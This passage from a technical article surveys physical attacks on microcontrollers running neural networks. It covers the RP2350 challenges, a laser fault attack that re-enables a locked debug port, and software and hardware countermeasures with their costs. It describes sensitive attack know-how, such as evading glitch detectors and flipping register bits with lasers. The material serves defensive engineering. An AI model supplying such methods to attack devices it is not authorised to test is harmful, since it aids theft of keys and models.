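At their highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage glitches, but Hextree found they still missed enough to make an attack feasible. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the prizewinners' own account, explains two of the gaps. The manufacturer had calibrated the detectors for the normal 150 MHz clock, but the USB start-up program runs on a slower one. The detectors also measure only at certain places on the chip, so a small electromagnetic coil can disturb a circuit elsewhere without setting them off. The cipher used as a sensor in the 28-nanometre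 accelerator has the same weakness against narrow faults.

Hextree also found that an attacker can measure the coprocessor's random delays through a side channel. This weakens the remedy that Saß and colleagues proposed, because an attacker who can see a delay as it happens may be able to time the fault around it. Before relying on the delays, a developer should therefore test whether they are visible in power traces.

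After the challenge, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detection works and how hard it is to inject several faults at uncertain times. It also concluded that laser attacks are cheaper and simpler than it had assumed.

### The revised chip and a $250,000 attack

The A4 revision, released in July 2025, blocked four of the five attacks and added other defences to the start-up code. It required changes only to the chip's wiring layers, and customers could use it as a direct replacement. This shows an advantage of public testing, although developers who bought the first version can't add all the fixes in software, because two of the four attacks had no workaround on that chip.

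In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team of the wallet maker Ledger, also broke the revised chip. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on a chip with debugging permanently disabled and the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. The team used a microscope that detects faint light from active transistors to find the register that controls debugging. It then changed two of the register's bits with laser pulses, which restored access to the trusted part of the chip and let the team read the protected secret.

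The chip stores eight copies of each critical setting, such as the debug lock, and treats the setting as active if at least three copies are active, so changing a single copy has no effect. But an ordinary register can override the permanent debug lock, which let the attackers bypass the redundancy. A designer who protects a setting against faults also has to protect every later circuit that can override it.

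The attack requires about $250,000 of laboratory equipment and involves removing part of the chip's package. That cost would deter most attackers who want one user's key, but it is less of an obstacle for a company that wants to copy a competitor's network and can afford to destroy a few units.

### The masked cipher that held

The RP2350's AES encryption software has done better so far. The chip normally keeps its program and data in an external flash chip, which an attacker can read directly. Raspberry Pi's software encrypts them and decrypts them into SRAM at start-up, as *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* explains. The AES code uses XOR shares and a random order of operations, the same methods used in masked and shuffled neural-network software.

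A second challenge, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, launched in July 2025 and offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on this code. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the company made the task easier by switching off the random order and the timing variations. It also extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. In its own tests, the company could distinguish a key of all 0s from one of all 1s, but couldn't use the difference to narrow down an unknown key.

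It is encouraging that nobody won the prize in those six months, but the prize is modest for months of specialist work. The cipher is also useful only while its key stays secret, and the fault attacks on the one-time memory could reveal the key without any power analysis.

This protection ends when the neural network's weights reach SRAM, so it doesn't stop power analysis of the inference. The network also has to fit in SRAM, and the keyword spotter in the 2024 survey is too large for the RP2350's 520 KB. The developer would have to decrypt it in parts or use a smaller network.

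### Defences that a compiler adds

Developers can also protect a program without any special hardware. Spensky, Machiry and colleagues, in *Glitching Demystified*, present GlitchResistor, an open-source compiler tool that adds several defences automatically:

- It checks the condition of a branch a second time with all the bits inverted, so that the same bit error is unlikely to fool both checks.
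- It keeps an inverted copy of each variable that the developer marks as sensitive and compares the two whenever the program reads it.
- It replaces status codes such as 0 and 1 with values that differ in at least eight bits.
- It adds a random delay of up to ten empty instructions before branches.

Inverting the second check matters because repeating the same check adds little protection. When the researchers attacked two identical checks in a row with two identical clock glitches, they succeeded only 1.6 to 6 times less often than against the first check alone.

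The test of the complete tool on a Cortex-M0 strongly favoured the attacker, who controlled the chip's clock directly and received a signal from the program exactly when to inject the fault. The table shows the successful attacks and detection rates for a loop that was especially easy to break and for an ordinary "if" statement.

| Attack | Loop | "If" statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glitch in one clock cycle | 10 in 107,811 (98.4% detected) | 0 in 107,811 (100% detected) |
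| Glitch over 10 to 100 cycles | 258 in 98,010 (79.2% detected) | 3 in 98,010 (99.7% detected) |

The best result against long glitches is therefore a success rate of 0.00306%. The paper's abstract gives it as 0.000306%, which is ten times too low.

Spensky and colleagues calculate the detection rate by dividing the number of alarms by the combined number of alarms and successes, leaving out attempts that failed without raising an alarm. In the loop test, only about 1% of the long glitches raised an alarm, but the detection rate was nearly 80% because there were nearly four alarms for every success.

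The device's response to an alarm therefore matters more than the low success rate. If it only restarts, an attacker making eight attempts per second would get past the "if" statement in a little over an hour on average. If it permanently erases its secrets at the first alarm, the attacker has to succeed before triggering one. Judging by the table, the attack would then succeed on about one device in five for the loop, but only one in 380 for the "if" statement. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on just three successes. Erasing secrets also means that a false alarm would disable the owner's product.

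### What the software defences cost

Spensky and colleagues measured the overhead on a Cortex-M4, using a small program that takes very little time to start.

| Protection | Start-up time | Program size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,736 cycles | 8,304 bytes |
| Everything except random delays | 2,082 cycles (20% more) | 9,556 bytes (15% more) |
| Everything | 184,761 cycles | 11,044 bytes (33% more) |

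The last start-up time is high mainly because the device updates the random number generator's seed in flash once per start, which takes about 178,000 cycles. At 84 MHz, the whole start-up would take about 2.2 milliseconds. Without the update, the overhead is 290%.

The delays would slow a neural network much more, because every pass through its innermost loop ends in a branch. An average of five empty instructions would raise a six-cycle MAC to at least eleven cycles, not counting the time to generate the random number. A developer should therefore use the tool for start-up code, access checks and the final decision, and protect the arithmetic with layer checksums.

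### Arm's advice to developers

Arm recommends many of the same measures. Yiu advises developers to add random delays when the program enters its trusted part, keep inverted copies of critical variables, and choose values for "true" and "false" that differ in many bits. A function should return "failed" unless it has completed every step, so that a fault that ends it early isn't mistaken for success. The program should also count its loop iterations. In a neural network, this count would detect the attack by Gaine and colleagues that stopped a layer after its first few filters.

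These measures make the code longer and harder to maintain. Yiu's protected version of a simple loop that copies numbers has two counters, two nested loops and several comparisons, yet it protects against only a single fault. Compilers may remove the extra checks as unnecessary, so the developer has to inspect the compiled program. The fault protection in Trusted Firmware-M, Arm's free reference software for TrustZone, also handles only simple single faults. Yiu acknowledges that attacks with several glitches have become practical and recommends combining measures against them.

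Dual-core lockstep is a stronger hardware defense. A second copy of the processor's logic runs the same program two or three clock cycles later, and a comparator checks for differences. Arm offers this as an option on the Cortex-M55 and M85. Yiu describes it as strong protection against faults but expects few commercial microcontrollers to include it, because it increases silicon area and power consumption. However, Spensky and colleagues cite earlier work that used faults to defeat two automotive microcontrollers, including one with lockstep, even though both met the strictest safety level for cars.

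Arm advises first deciding whether a product needs physical protection. Yiu considers it excessive for a cheap device whose only secret is, for example, a Bluetooth pairing key. For a neural network, the decision depends on whether the weights or the user's data are worth more than the attack would cost.

### What a security certificate covers

Manufacturers can have an independent laboratory test a chip's resistance to physical attacks. At Level 3 of PSA Certified, a scheme for connected devices, the laboratory tries both software and physical attacks on the chip's root of trust, the part that handles start-up, keys and other basic security functions. Under SESIP, a related evaluation standard, the manufacturer lists the security functions it wants tested and can include resistance to physical attacks.

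Neither scheme automatically covers inference. Trusted Firmware-M, which follows PSA Certified's interfaces, provides security services for cryptography, secure storage, firmware updates and proof of the device's identity, but not for neural networks. A certificate for these functions is good evidence that the chip can protect a key or reject altered firmware, but not that the weights stay secret during inference or that a fault can't change the output. A developer who needs that assurance has to check which functions the certificate covers and have the inference code tested separately.
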